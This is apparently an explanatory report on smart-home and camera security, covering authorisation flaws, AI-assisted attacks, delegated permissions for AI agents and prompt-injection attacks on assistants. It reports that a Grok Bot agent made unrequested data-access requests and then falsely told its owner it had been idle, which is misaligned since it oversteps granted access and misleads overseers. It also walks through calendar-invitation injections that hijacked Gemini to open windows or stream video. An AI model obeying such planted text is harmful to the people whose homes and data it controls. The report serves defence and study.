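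Suppose 7,000 vacuums share a message server and each owner has one token. The table shows how two versions of the server would respond to the same owner's requests.

| What the owner's program requests | Server that checks only identity | Server that ties each token to its device |
|---|---|---|
| Messages from the owner's vacuum | Sends them | Sends them |
| Messages from a stranger's vacuum, by serial number | Sends them | Refuses |
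| Messages from every vacuum | Sends messages from all 7,000 | Refuses, or sends only the owner's |

Both servers authenticate the owner correctly, but only the server in the right-hand column authorises each request, by checking that the token belongs with the device. A thief who steals ten tokens can therefore reach only ten homes through that server, but all 7,000 through the other.

The lookup has to cover everything a device can do. A server might check the token before sending video but not before sending a floor plan or accepting a command to move. The lookup also has to run on every machine that answers requests, as DJI learned on 10 February.

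### Testing one customer's credential on another's device

A manufacturer can look for this fault without touching any real customer's data:

1. The tester registers two devices to two separate accounts, with no sharing between them.
2. Signed in to one account, the tester uses every function on its own device and records the requests that the app sends.
3. The tester repeats each request with the other device's serial number in it. Every one should fail.
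4. The tester asks for all devices at once. The server should refuse or return only the account's own device.
5. The tester repeats the whole exercise on the servers for every region, and again after each update.

Testers can also simulate a resale by moving one of the devices to a new account, after which the old owner's token should stop working.

Security certificates can't replace this test. According to DJI's *Your Home, Your Data, Your Control*, the Romo earned three security certifications in 2025, before anyone reported the flaw. One covered matters such as default passwords and secure updates, and another involved penetration testing, in which specialists attack a product with its maker's permission. A buyer could therefore have chosen a highly rated vacuum and still had its messages go to a stranger. The testers didn't necessarily overlook the flaw, since it may have entered DJI's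 servers after those tests.

DJI says the testing company TÜV SÜD has since tested the app and a later model, the Romo P2, and found only low-risk problems. Buyers of any product should ask whether such testing included the vendor's servers and whether the testers tried to access one account's device with another account's credentials.

### Accounts that open every camera

Even if a server ties each customer's token to the right device, it may still have an account that opens every device. In March 2021 Bloomberg reported that hackers had broken into Verkada, which runs surveillance cameras for other organisations through its cloud, and could see live video from up to 150,000 cameras. The reported customers included Tesla, the internet company Cloudflare, health organisations and police forces.

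According to the security site Naked Security, one of the hackers, Tillie Kottmann, said they got in with the username and password of a "Super Admin" account, which they had found exposed on the internet. The account had access to every customer's cameras, so a per-device check would have let it through each time. Bloomberg saw footage that supported the claim. The live feeds stopped after Bloomberg contacted Verkada, which disabled its internal administrator accounts.

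Companies sometimes publish credentials by mistake. According to DroneXL, the researcher Kevin Finisterre found in 2017 that DJI's developers had left keys to the company's cloud storage in public code. The keys gave access to customers' flight logs, passport scans and driving licences.

Naked Security advises against creating accounts of this kind and recommends acting on alerts when someone tries to reach restricted material. If a support engineer needs to look at a customer's broken camera, the company can get the customer's agreement and then grant access to that one camera for an hour, so that a leaked password would expose very little. The same reasoning applies to an AI assistant that a vendor connects to its support tools.

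The Dahua break-ins worked differently from both the DJI and the Verkada cases, because the attackers had to open each camera separately.

| | DJI, 2026 | Verkada, 2021 | Dahua, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the person had | The token for his own vacuum | An administrator's username and password | Weak passwords, old flaws and guessed serial numbers |
| What it opened | About 7,000 vacuums, plus power stations | Up to 150,000 cameras | One camera at a time: 14,530 in CameraSwarm, and an unknown number in CERT-UA's cases |
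| What was missing | A check that the token belonged to the device | A limit on what one account could open | Strong passwords and updates on each camera, and limits on guessing |
| Who can fix it | DJI | Verkada | Each owner, and Dahua for its connection service |

CERT-UA has not said who the victims were, when the break-ins happened or who was responsible. The Hacker News notes similarities with CameraSwarm, but these don't establish that the same person was behind both. Cybernews' *Ukraine warns hackers are exploiting China-made Dahua cameras* reports that officials in Kyiv worry about Russian intelligence using the cameras to track military movements.

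The figures also count different things. The DJI and Verkada figures count the devices that one credential could have opened, and nobody claims that a person looked through all of them. CameraSwarm's 14,530 counts devices that the operator did get into. Breaking into them one by one took 35 days of automated work, while the Verkada password gave access to ten times as many cameras at once.

### What end-to-end encryption would have changed

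If a server sends an end-to-end encrypted message to the wrong person, that person cannot read it. Had DJI encrypted the Romo's video, sound and maps this way, Azdoufal's program would have collected thousands of unreadable files. The server can still deliver encrypted messages because it only needs to read their labels, not their contents, to know where to send them.

Some information would still have leaked, including serial numbers, internet addresses and the times each robot was active. Encrypting the video also doesn't stop a stranger from sending a command. To prevent that, the robot itself has to reject any command that doesn't come from a phone its owner has approved.

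End-to-end encryption also guards against access by the company's own staff, which customer-side checks don't address. TechSpot points out that makers of smart home devices, and potentially their employees, can see a great deal of customers' private lives. DJI stressed that it keeps data from Romos in places such as Europe on servers in the United States. Finisterre replied that this doesn't stop employees in China from reading it. DJI now says end-to-end encryption protects Romo customers' data, and promises a mode in which the robot uploads no video or maps. It hasn't said whether the encryption covers status messages.

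If only Verkada's customers had held the encryption keys, the Super Admin account could not have opened their video. As with Ring, the company's servers could not have analysed the video either, for example to raise an alarm when someone enters a closed area. For customers who want that analysis, Naked Security suggests encrypting the video from the camera to the analysis servers. That leaves fewer places where someone can steal the video, but an administrator with access to the analysed video can still watch it.

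Encryption would have helped the owners of the Dahua cameras least, because the intruders signed in to the cameras themselves, and a camera has the picture before any encryption happens. A design like Ring's, in which a password alone does not unlock the recordings, would stop an intruder who has only guessed the password, but not one who controls the camera's software and can copy each picture as the camera takes it.

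### What an attack costs when AI does the work

Azdoufal's experience is the usual example of AI making this kind of discovery easier. Lichtenberg (2026), in *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums*, writes that AI coding tools help people with less technical knowledge find and exploit flaws. That is plausible, but Azdoufal works in technology, and nobody measured how long the job would have taken him without the assistant. Once he had the token, he could access thousands of vacuums because of the missing check.

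There are firmer numbers for attacks on websites. In October 2026 Reuters reported that Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, had observed a Chinese-speaking hacker at work. The hacker gave AI agents instructions of fewer than 100 Chinese characters and left them to break into online shops and company sites. According to the Reuters report, published in The Business Times as *AI agents targeted 1,200 websites and compromised more than 100*, the agents tried over 1,200 sites from 25 September and got into more than 100. A successful break-in typically took about 23 hours.

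Fagerland estimated that the AI use cost about $5,000 in total, or $50 for each success. The $50 includes the cost of failed attempts, and the average for each site the agents tried was only about $4. The $50 figure is an outsider's estimate and leaves out whatever the hacker spent on equipment and preparation, but 23 hours of a skilled person's time would cost far more. In one case the agents found no weakness in a company's main application, so they searched for its other systems, found a control panel on the internet and broke in through that. An old administration page that a camera vendor has forgotten is likely to be attacked in the same way.

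Per-device authorisation raises an attacker's cost per device. Suppose stealing one vacuum owner's token costs $50. If the server checks only identity, that token gives the thief access to 7,000 vacuums for less than a cent each. If the server ties tokens to devices, each vacuum costs $50, and all 7,000 cost $350,000. Omitting this check becomes more dangerous as attacks get cheaper, but the check remains just as effective where it is in place.

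The cost falls further for attackers who hijack somebody else's AI model, as in the attacks Symantec recorded. Symantec set up a decoy server that looked like an unprotected model, and the operators of the attack tool sent it their complete instructions, expecting the model to carry them out. According to Help Net Security, the instructions allowed up to 100,000 steps and came with about 74 tools, including some for scanning the internet and copying databases. The cryptocurrency-mining script for camera servers arrived a day later from a different address, and the decoy captured it without running it.

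Symantec's researchers say the individual techniques are not new, and that the danger comes from combining them so that an operator can set a goal and leave the rest to the model. In June 2026, the security company Sysdig caught another attacker using somebody else's exposed model to run a hacking tool. People who run their own AI model at home to describe camera clips should therefore include the model's server in the inventory, require a password for it and keep it off the open internet.

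Neither the Reuters case nor the Symantec case shows that anyone took camera footage. Reuters could not establish how much data the website hackers took, if any, and the mining script was meant to use the camera server's computing power. CameraSwarm collected pictures, but its methods did not require AI, and neither did those Check Point saw in Israel.

In laboratory tests for *VEXAIoT*, Swinea, Aryal and colleagues (2026) used one AI agent to look for weaknesses and plan attacks, and another to carry them out. The targets were two systems built to be easy to break into, one of them modelled on IoT devices. The agents succeeded in 95% of 260 runs across ten kinds of attack, and most kinds took under two minutes on average.

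That success rate is weak evidence of how the agents would perform against a well-maintained camera. The researchers gave the agents the target's address, told them which tools they had and supplied a database of known flaws, so the experiment measured how reliably AI can exploit the kind of flaws that updates fix. The agents also started on the same network as their target, and some attacks depended on capturing a password as an administrator signed in. Putting the camera on a separate network section and encrypting its login page would have removed both advantages.

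Manufacturers can use the same methods on their own products. In *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026), an AI system took over four of the five computers in a test network for about $28.50. The computers were not IoT devices, but the price suggests that automated testing could become routine even for makers of cheap cameras. In *ALIoTh*, Pironti, Arena and colleagues (2026) have designed a system for IoT products that asks for a person's approval before drastic actions such as changing a device's firmware. They have not yet published results. One of their three planned targets is a message server that lets anyone subscribe to other devices' messages, a fault similar to the one in DJI's server.

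## Giving an AI system its own identity and narrow permissions

A server that ties every token to the right device still cannot identify who is using the token. If a camera owner types the account password into an AI agent's settings, the vendor's server handles the agent's requests as the owner's. The agent can then delete recordings or invite new users to the account, even if the owner only wanted the agent to check whether a parcel had arrived.

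When an agent borrows its owner's login, the audit log shows the owner's name beside everything the agent did, so nobody can work out later which of them deleted a clip. To stop the agent, the owner has to change the password, which may also sign out every phone in the house. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* describes the same problem in companies, where agents often work under shared or borrowed credentials and nobody can establish what acted or for whom.

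### Lending part of the owner's access

The alternative is delegation. The agent gets an identity of its own, and the owner lends it a small part of the owner's access. Suppose the owner asks at 14:00 whether the parcel is on the doorstep:

1. The vendor registers the agent as a separate identity and records who is responsible for it.
2. The agent asks for what it needs, which is the live picture from the front-door camera for ten minutes.
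3. The owner approves the request on the vendor's own page, as in Google's OAuth process.
4. The vendor's server issues a token that names the agent, the owner, the camera, the action and the expiry time. The server signs the token, so it can detect any alteration.
5. The agent attaches the token to each request, and the server compares the two before it answers.
6. At 14:10 the token stops working. The owner can revoke it sooner.

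| Time | What the agent requests | How the server responds |
|---|---|---|
| 14:03 | Live picture, front door | Sends it |
| 14:04 | Yesterday's recordings, front door | Refuses, because the token covers a different action |
| 14:05 | Live picture, nursery | Refuses, because the token covers a different camera |
| 14:12 | Live picture, front door | Refuses, because the token has expired |

No language model takes part in these decisions, so the agent cannot talk the server into an exception.

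Many OAuth services issue a refresh token along with the access token. A program can exchange this longer-lasting credential for new access tokens without asking the owner again. An agent that holds a refresh token therefore has standing access, even if each access token lasts only ten minutes.

Revocation can also be delayed, because some servers check only a token's signature and expiry time and accept a revoked token until it expires. The delay is at most ten minutes in this example, but it could be a month with a 30-day token. A server avoids it by checking each token against a list of revoked ones.

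Most tokens work for whoever holds them, which makes them worth stealing. NIST (2026) finalised guidelines in September on how organisations can avoid exposing tokens to attackers. Organisations can also keep tokens away from the agent altogether. NewCore's *xAI's Grok Bot Reached for Corporate Data Unprompted, Then Said It Hadn't* (2026), a press release from a company that sells access controls for AI agents, recommends storing them in a gateway, a program that passes the agent's requests on to outside services.

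### One parcel and 24 permissions

Suppose each of the six cameras allows four actions: showing the live picture, playing recordings, changing settings and deleting recordings. That makes 6 × 4 = 24 device-action pairs. Checking for a parcel requires one pair for ten minutes, while a standing grant opens all 24 for 30 days, or 43,200 minutes. Multiplying pairs by minutes gives a rough measure of the total access granted.

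| Grant | Pairs | Minutes | Pairs × minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One parcel check | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| One check a day for 30 days | 1 | 300 | 300 |
| Front-door live picture, standing for 30 days | 1 | 43,200 | 43,200 |
| Every camera and action, standing for 30 days | 24 | 43,200 | 1,036,800 |

The full standing grant allows about 104,000 times as much access as the single check. The extra pairs account for a factor of 24, and the extra time for a factor of 4,320.

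By this measure, shortening a grant helps much more than narrowing it. But the measure treats every pair as equally harmful, and an agent can delete a month of recordings in a moment. A time limit does little to prevent that, so an owner should not grant permission to delete.

Permission to play recordings should specify which dates the agent may view, as well as how long its access lasts. Otherwise, an agent with a ten-minute token could open every clip the camera has stored. The permission could, for example, cover only today's clips.

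The daily check gives access to very little, but the owner has to approve it 30 times. Most systems reduce that work by using a rule to approve or refuse some requests automatically.

### Roles, attributes and individual grants

When a request arrives, the server looks up the agent's role, some facts about the agent and the camera, or a grant that someone made for this one case, depending on the access rules.

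| Basis of the rule | A rule that would allow the parcel check | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Any agent with the role "household assistant" may view every camera live | The nursery comes with the doorstep, and the role grows whenever a new job needs something more |
| Attribute | An agent may view a camera marked "outdoor" on a day when a delivery is due | Someone moves the camera indoors and forgets to change the marking |
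| Individual grant | This agent may view the front-door camera live until 14:10 | Someone has to approve every grant |

Roles suit people whose jobs change slowly. A security company can give all its night guards the same role and remove a guard from it when he leaves. Roles suit AI agents less well, because one agent may check for a parcel in the morning and look for a lost cat in the afternoon, and a role that covers both jobs gives it more access than either one needs.

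Attributes can match the task more closely, but they depend on somebody keeping the facts up to date. They can also let an outsider influence what the agent can access. If the system treats an email from a courier as proof that a delivery is due, anyone who can fake such an email can give the agent access to the camera.

A fourth approach bases access on relationships. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) cites Google's Zanzibar, which stores permissions as links between users and objects and follows those links to decide whether to allow access. This suits a shared family camera, since access can depend on who owns the camera and whom the owner has invited.

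A large network can combine these methods. A role can set the limit of an agent's access, attributes can narrow that to the relevant cameras and hours, and anything sensitive can require individual approval. In an office with 300 cameras, a person couldn't approve every request by hand but could approve each search of the cameras outside the medical room.

### What NIST proposes

The February 2026 concept paper by Booth and colleagues proposes a project, not a set of rules. NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) would build a working example from commercial products and publish a guide to it. The project would look for ways to do the following:

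- tell agents apart from people
- control what each agent may do
- link each agent to the person it acts for
- log its actions under its own identity
- track where its instructions and data came from

The paper would build mostly on standards that companies already use. OAuth would supply the tokens. SPIFFE, a framework for issuing cryptographic identities to running software, could identify the agents. SCIM, a standard for managing accounts across many systems, could create and revoke those identities, so that an office retiring an agent could end its access to the cameras, door locks and email system together. For permissions, the paper suggests NGAC, an attribute-based standard that can change its policies in response to events.

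Booth and colleagues leave open how to judge the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined from several sources, and whether the user is entitled to see the result. This question matters especially for camera networks. A guard might have permission to view each of 50 cameras and still not be entitled to a map of one colleague's movements over a day. None of the rules in the table above would catch this, since each applies to one request at a time.

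The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST then began a series of posts. In August, *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026) argued that agents need a strong identity foundation, and in October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026) set out ten principles. As Biometric Update summarises them, an agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. People should intervene when the stakes are higher. The principles also separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try, and call for a log that the agent cannot alter.

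The February paper left individuals' agents for possible later work. According to Biometric Update, the October principles cover consumers as well as companies, and the NCCoE intends to demonstrate both. The project's planned scope therefore includes the household camera assistant.

The demonstration was still only a plan in November 2026, according to the description of Galluzzo's conference session. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* lists its status as "Soliciting Comments" and gives no closing date. (SI stands for "super intelligence", the term that a September 2026 executive order requires US agencies to use for AI.) NIST also concedes that current standards and technology do not fully meet every principle. Camera vendors can adopt the principles now, but NIST has not finished its guide, so buyers cannot yet ask for products that follow it.

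### How AC4A checks permissions outside the model

Sharma and Grossman have built one version of the check that NIST describes. Their program, AC4A, sits between an agent and the applications it uses and intercepts every call. They treat the agent as untrusted even when nobody intends harm, because a language model can misread a request. For example, an agent asked to find room in a calendar might make room by deleting existing events.

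A permission in AC4A consists of a resource and an action. Resources form a tree, like folders on a computer, so permission to read the calendar for 2026 covers every month and day in it. Sharma and Grossman worked with calendars, flights and bank cards, but a camera vendor could build a similar tree with a branch for each camera and smaller branches for each day's recordings. A request would then go through these steps:

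1. The agent asks to play the front-door recordings from Monday to Wednesday.
2. A function written by the vendor translates the call into the permissions it needs, in this case "play" for each of the three days.
3. AC4A takes the permissions that the owner has granted for playing and removes from the list whatever each one covers.
4. If nothing is left, the call goes through. If anything is left, AC4A blocks the call and shows the owner what is missing.

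If an agent requests recordings from Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday but the owner has granted only Monday and Tuesday, AC4A subtracts the granted days from the requested ones. Wednesday remains, so the agent gets none of the recordings until it drops Wednesday from its request or the owner grants that day too. AC4A repeats the subtraction for each action, so permission to play recordings doesn't let the agent delete them.

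Some agents work by viewing and clicking on web pages. Before such an agent receives a page, AC4A hides the parts that the agent has no permission for. Anything not listed as protected stays visible. If a vendor added a live thumbnail to its page, the agent could see it until someone added it to the list.

Sharma and Grossman tested AC4A with two demonstrations. In the first, an agent could play noughts and crosses but could not read or delete the record of past games without permission. In the second, an agent had to find a free day in an Outlook calendar, book a flight on Expedia and pay for it. Permission to read the calendar for June 2026 did not let it read July or add an event in June. It could search for flights but could not book one until the user approved that flight, and it needed another approval for the card details. The same permissions worked whether the agent called the applications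 directly or used their web pages.

These demonstrations show that AC4A does what its designers intended. Sharma and Grossman triggered the forbidden requests themselves and report no rates, so their work doesn't show how often AC4A would block a legitimate task or how well ordinary people would set the permissions.

The AC4A paper calls access control "necessary but insufficient", because the system enforces whatever permissions it receives, including bad ones. An agent with permission to change one event on a given day could use it to delete another event on the same day. Permitted data can also reveal forbidden data. If this week's calendar marks a meeting as weekly, an agent can infer that the meeting will also take place next week without reading next week's calendar. Similarly, an agent allowed to watch only the doorstep can learn when the neighbours opposite leave for work. Access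 control alone does not stop planted instructions, but it limits what an agent can do after reading them.

AC4A also relies on the vendor's function for translating each call into the access it needs. If that function lists only January data for a call that also reads February data, AC4A will let the February data through. Sharma and Grossman consider the work of writing and maintaining these translations their system's biggest practical weakness.

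Permissions in AC4A last until someone removes them. An owner who grants access to October and later to the whole of 2026 might remove the 2026 permission but overlook the one for October, leaving the agent with access to that month. After revoking a permission, the owner should therefore have the agent try the action again and check that it fails. Permission for a branch also covers whatever the developer adds to that branch later. This is convenient for a calendar, but an owner who gave an agent access to the "front door" branch in March might find in June that the vendor has added a face-recognition record to it.

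### When the narrow interface is too narrow

People also widen permissions deliberately, because narrow ones block tasks they want the system to do. Home Assistant, a widely used open-source program for running a smart home, has a restricted interface for language models that accepts a fixed range of requests and applies them only to devices made available to it. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez (2026), in *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents*, decided against using this interface because its scope was very limited and it excluded all administrative tasks. They wanted agents that could also repair failed automations and deal with offline devices.

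Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez of Oregon State University used Home Assistant's general interface instead and added their own safeguards. They gave the agent a temporary token that an authorised user could revoke at once. They wrote each of its tools by hand, blocked the agent's access to the operating system and network settings, and connected no critical devices. When they asked the agent for restricted information, it tried the tools it had and failed to get the information.

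That is a careful set-up for a laboratory, but the limits on the agent depended heavily on its tools. The researchers intended the token to simulate a privileged user's access. An agent that can run its own code could use such a token to send requests that none of its tools would make. A household copying the experiment should limit the token as well.

The experiment also gives some idea of how often a model gets household commands wrong. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez used 250 test cases from HomeBench, a collection of 175,000 smart-home tasks. All 250 came from its hardest category, in which one request involves several devices and mixes valid and invalid instructions. They report that the best model in the original HomeBench tests had a success score of only 38% in this category.

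Their own results are F1 scores, which aren't error rates. F1 combines precision (the share of the model's commands that were right) with recall (the share of the required commands that it gave):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If a request needs four commands and the model gets three right but sends the fourth to the wrong room, precision, recall and F1 are all 75%, even though the household did not get what it asked for. F1 also gives a wrong command the same weight whether it switches on a lamp or unlocks a door.

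| Model | Plain model | With optimised prompts | As an agent that reasons and acts in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 | 86.3% | 89.9% | 88.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 86.7% | 88.6% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 86.2% | 86.2% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.0% | 85.4% | 77.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 46.4% | 52.4% | 45.4% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 34.3% | 37.7% | 27.7% |

Every model except Grok scored lower when working in a loop, which is what makes a model an agent. Most of the drops are too small to be sure of, because the margin of error with 250 cases is up to about six percentage points. The researchers chose their commercial models partly for their low cost, and better models are available, so the scores don't show the best an assistant can do. They may be close to what a hobbyist running a free model at home would get.

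The four strongest models did much worse on failures such as power cuts, broken automations and sensors that disagree, scoring between 41% and 49%. Qwen and Gemma scored poorly on both kinds of task. This test had only 25 cases, written by an AI model and checked by the researchers, so its results can't be used to rank the models. But the researchers chose the wider interface because of jobs like these, and the four strongest models were less reliable at the tasks that seem to call for the broadest permissions.

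An owner could handle this by letting the agent read error logs and suggest a repair, while keeping the permission to carry it out. This is somewhat less convenient, but a wrong diagnosis then wastes a few minutes of the owner's time and leaves the alarm switched on.

### The Grok Bot requests

An agent can also use a standing grant for a purpose the owner never intended. NewCore reports that two of xAI's Grok Bot agents, on the accounts of NewCore employees, made 31 requests for company data in five days without being asked. The requests went to services including Gmail, Google Calendar, Slack, GitHub and Notion. None succeeded, because NewCore's gateway held each one for the owner's approval and let it lapse after three minutes without an answer.

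NewCore noticed the first account by accident, when the gateway prompted an employee to approve a request he had not made. The company then set up a second account as a test. Its owner gave the bot some real work and turned down four offers of regular check-ins in one afternoon, and the bot said it would stop offering. Buzzarena's *Ils demandent à Grok de ne plus agir sans autorisation*, citing NewCore's report, says the last conversation ended at 16:14, the next request came at 7:46 the following morning, and the bot made twelve requests by about noon. When the owner asked about them that evening, the bot said it had been idle.

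According to NewCore's press release, the employee declined four offers of a feature he could see, while background checks that he couldn't see continued. Some retellings overstate these refusals. UA.News' *Grok Bot AI agent sent 31 data access requests without user commands*, for example, says that he told the bot four times not to act independently. The background checks started on the platform's servers and left no trace in the chat history, which may also explain the false denial, since according to Buzzarena the bot looked through its history before it answered.

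xAI's support team confirmed to NewCore that the requests came from a built-in feature and that neither users nor administrators could turn it off. On 12 November, eight days after NewCore contacted the company, xAI added a switch. Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data* quotes an xAI product update telling administrators that they can now turn off "Proactive messages", and a reply from the support team saying that the setting is on by default. The company did not answer questions from either the Daily Caller News Foundation or Ars Technica, whose report UA.News relays. So xAI accepts that the feature exists, but it has not publicly addressed the charge that the access was unauthorised.

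The charge depends on what the employees agreed to when they connected their accounts. xAI's documentation mentioned that the bot checks in on its own but, according to NewCore, not that it would read data from connected services. An employee who connects a calendar to ask about today's meetings has not obviously agreed to let the bot search it at night.

NewCore sells the kind of gateway that blocked the requests, and the count of 31 comes from its own logs, so the number deserves some caution. But xAI's confirmation makes the basic account credible. According to Playtech's *Grok, inteligența artificială a lui Elon Musk, a încercat să acceseze e-mailuri*, which relays a report by Dark Reading, the requests were all attempts to read, although the connected services also allowed the bot to send emails and change events.

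No cameras were involved, but a camera assistant with standing access could run the same kind of background check, looking through the nursery camera at night for something useful to report. Telling it in the chat to stop would not withdraw its permission. The owner has to disconnect the camera or revoke the token, then confirm in the vendor's log that the requests have stopped.

### Approval fatigue

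NewCore's gateway worked because nobody approved the requests. Cybernews' *Grok Bot kept trying to access company data* describes a system in which users must approve each request before an agent can reach a connected service. The 31 requests come to about three a day for each account, which a person can easily read. Twelve in a morning are harder, and someone with several agents might get dozens. At some point people start approving requests without reading them, which is known as approval fatigue. The approval then protects nothing, and anyone reading the log would wrongly think that a person had considered every request.

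Neither NewCore nor Sharma and Grossman measured how quickly this happens. AC4A does show where a tired user is likely to end up, because it offers four ways of dealing with a blocked request:

- **Ask:** the agent asks the user for the missing permission.
- **Skip:** the agent looks for a way round that doesn't need the permission, or asks how to proceed.
- **Infer:** a language model drafts the permission and the user confirms it.
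- **YOLO:** a language model drafts the permission and the system grants it at once.

Sharma and Grossman say that the last setting offers no security beyond a log, and that planted instructions could influence the model in the last two settings. A user who confirms every draft without reading it is in effect using the YOLO setting.

The best remedy is for the agent to ask only about requests that matter. NewCore recommends requiring approval by default for potentially risky actions that an agent takes when no one is present. Suppose three of the house's six cameras are outdoors. The owner could set rules that allow the live picture from those three and forbid deletion on all six. These rules would settle nine of the 24 camera-action pairs. The agent would have to ask about the other 15, but a parcel-checking assistant will rarely need most of them.

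This rule lets the agent view the outdoor cameras at any time, which means the owner has granted three pairs for the whole month, an eighth of the full standing grant by the earlier measure. But it also makes requests to play the nursery recordings rare enough for the owner to read them. Each request should name the camera, the action and the dates in one sentence, and it should lapse if nobody answers.

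## Keeping planted instructions from misusing permitted access

A token records which camera or lock an assistant may use and until when, but not who wanted the request made. Suppose an owner lets an assistant read her calendar and unlock her front door. A stranger sends her a calendar invitation whose title contains an instruction to unlock the door. When she asks what is on today, the assistant reads that title, and it may follow the instruction because its language model receives her words and the stranger's as one stretch of text. If it does, the lock receives a valid request from a permitted assistant and opens.

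Computer scientists call this the confused deputy problem, in which someone who lacks a permission gets a program that has it to act for them. An assistant that can unlock a door for its owner can also unlock it for a stranger, so a defence has to take account of where the request came from.

### The calendar invitation attack on Gemini

In the best-known demonstration on home devices, from early 2025, Nassi, Cohen and Yair attacked three assistants built on Google's Gemini models: the web app, the mobile app and Google Assistant (*Invitation Is All You Need!*, 2025). They planted instructions in places such as the title of a calendar invitation or the subject line of an email, then asked the assistant about upcoming meetings or recent mail, as any user might. This let them operate windows and a boiler. The researchers used their own accounts and devices, but an attacker would need to know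 only the victim's email address.

They describe 14 scenarios in five classes.

| Class | What the planted text does | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term context poisoning | Changes the assistant's answers in one conversation | Abusive replies, spam, phishing |
| Long-term memory poisoning | Gets into the assistant's saved memory and affects later conversations | Disinformation |
| Tool misuse | Misuses the same tool that read the text | Deleting or adding calendar events |
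| Automatic agent invocation | Sets off a different tool | Opening windows, switching on a boiler, switching lights on or off |
| Automatic app invocation | Opens other apps on an Android phone | Downloading a file, locating the user, streaming video, stealing meeting details, stealing emails, a self-spreading worm |

Google had partly prepared for the attacks on home devices. Only the main model could start a tool, so the calendar tool could not operate a window by itself. But the calendar tool passed its results, including the planted text, back to the main model. The text included an instruction to wait until the user next said something like "thanks". When the user did, the main model opened the windows as if the user had just asked it to.

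In the video attack, Nassi and colleagues got the assistant to open Zoom on the phone and join their own meeting, which then showed live video from the phone's camera. They did this once through an invitation and once through an email. In another attack, the assistant opened a web address that sent the titles of six meetings to an outside server. They didn't attack a home security camera, but a phone on a bedside table can capture as much as one.

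The paper doesn't report how often each attack worked, so it shows that the attacks were possible but not that they were reliable. It describes new experiments for 11 of the 14 scenarios. Nassi and colleagues infer from their other results that phishing and the worm would work, and for disinformation they rely on an earlier demonstration by others.

### Recomputing the risk rating

Nassi and colleagues adapted a method that carmakers use for rating cyber threats. They scored six factors from 0 to 3, where a higher number means an easier attack, and averaged the scores to get a likelihood. The table gives the scores for an attack that opens a window, with and without the defences they propose.

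| Factor | Without the defences | With the defences |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 3 (a laptop) | 1 (a cluster of specialised processors) |
| Expertise | 2 (a computing graduate) | 1 (an AI specialist) |
| Window of opportunity | 3 (any time) | 3 (any time) |
| Knowledge needed | 2 (the victim's email address) | 0 (how the defences work inside) |
| Preparation time | 3 (under a day) | 0 (several months) |
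| User's part | 2 (a routine question) | 2 (a routine question) |
| Average | 15 ÷ 6 = 2.5 | 7 ÷ 6 = 1.17 |

An average of 2.4 or more counts as "very likely", and one from 0.6 up to 1.2 as "unlikely". The overall impact is the worst of four ratings, for money, daily operations, safety and privacy. Opening a window rates as minor for operations because it is easy to reverse, severe for safety because a burglar could climb in, and critical for privacy because someone could photograph the person inside. The overall impact is therefore critical. Combining impact and likelihood in a grid gives a Critical risk before the defences and a Medium risk after them.

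The paper rates 73% of the threats High to Critical, but it lists four critical, two very high and four high, or ten of 14 (71%). The 73% matches 11 of 15, presumably because the results table lists the Zoom attack twice, once for each route. The bigger limitation is that 13 of the 14 scenarios have the same likelihood score, so the ratings mostly reflect how bad each outcome would be.

With the proposed defences, the estimated risk of every threat drops to between Very Low and Medium. These are estimates because nobody had built the full set of defences and attacked it. For the window, one more point on any factor, such as for needing a month of preparation instead of several, would raise the average to 1.33 and the risk to High.

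### Attacks since then

Nassi and colleagues told Google about the attacks in February 2025. In a statement that June, Google called the techniques "theoretical" and said it had added confirmation for sensitive actions, stricter handling of web addresses, and classifiers to detect planted instructions. The study therefore describes earlier versions of the assistants.

Other attacks have worked since. SafeBreach, the security company where Yair works, reported another to Google in August 2025, and Google dealt with it in mid-November. In January 2026 the security company Miggo disclosed that an invitation could still make Gemini copy a user's private meetings into a new calendar event. The Hacker News' *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites* (2026) reports that in many company calendars the attacker could read that event, while the user saw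 only a harmless answer. Android Authority's *This Gemini Calendar trick turns a simple invite into a privacy nightmare* (2026) quotes Miggo's head of research as saying the attack got past the changes Google had made after the first study. Google has since blocked this attack.

Miggo used ordinary sentences in an ordinary invitation, which makes "several months" of preparation look optimistic. This doesn't refute the Medium rating, because that rating assumed stricter defences than the ones Google listed.

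*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test, a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models from several companies. Home automation was among the settings. In most scenarios, an attempt counted as a success only if the model took the harmful action and hid it from the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In a later test using attacks that had already worked on at least one model, 16% succeeded against Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45% against its predecessor.

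Even a 0.5% success rate matters, because an attacker can easily send many invitations. If attempts were independent, 100 of them would have a 39% chance of at least one success. They weren't fully independent, because every attempt against Opus 4.5 failed in 24 of 37 scenarios, while some succeeded in the other 13. Unlike a stranger, the contestants could also read the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper limit for attacks of this kind, but still conclude that better-trained models also need defences in the surrounding system.

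### Filters that look for suspicious content

The simplest precaution is to keep strangers' text away from the assistant. *The Google Calendar Setting That Could Put You at Risk* (Captain, 2026) recommends changing Google Calendar's settings so that an invitation appears only after the user has responded to it. This doesn't stop instructions planted in emails, or in an invitation the user accepts from a former partner or a colleague.

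Whatever gets through goes to a filter, usually a small AI model that checks content for attacks. Filters don't interrupt anyone, and a company can improve them on its servers within days of learning about a new kind of attack. But an attacker can keep rewording the text until it passes the filter.

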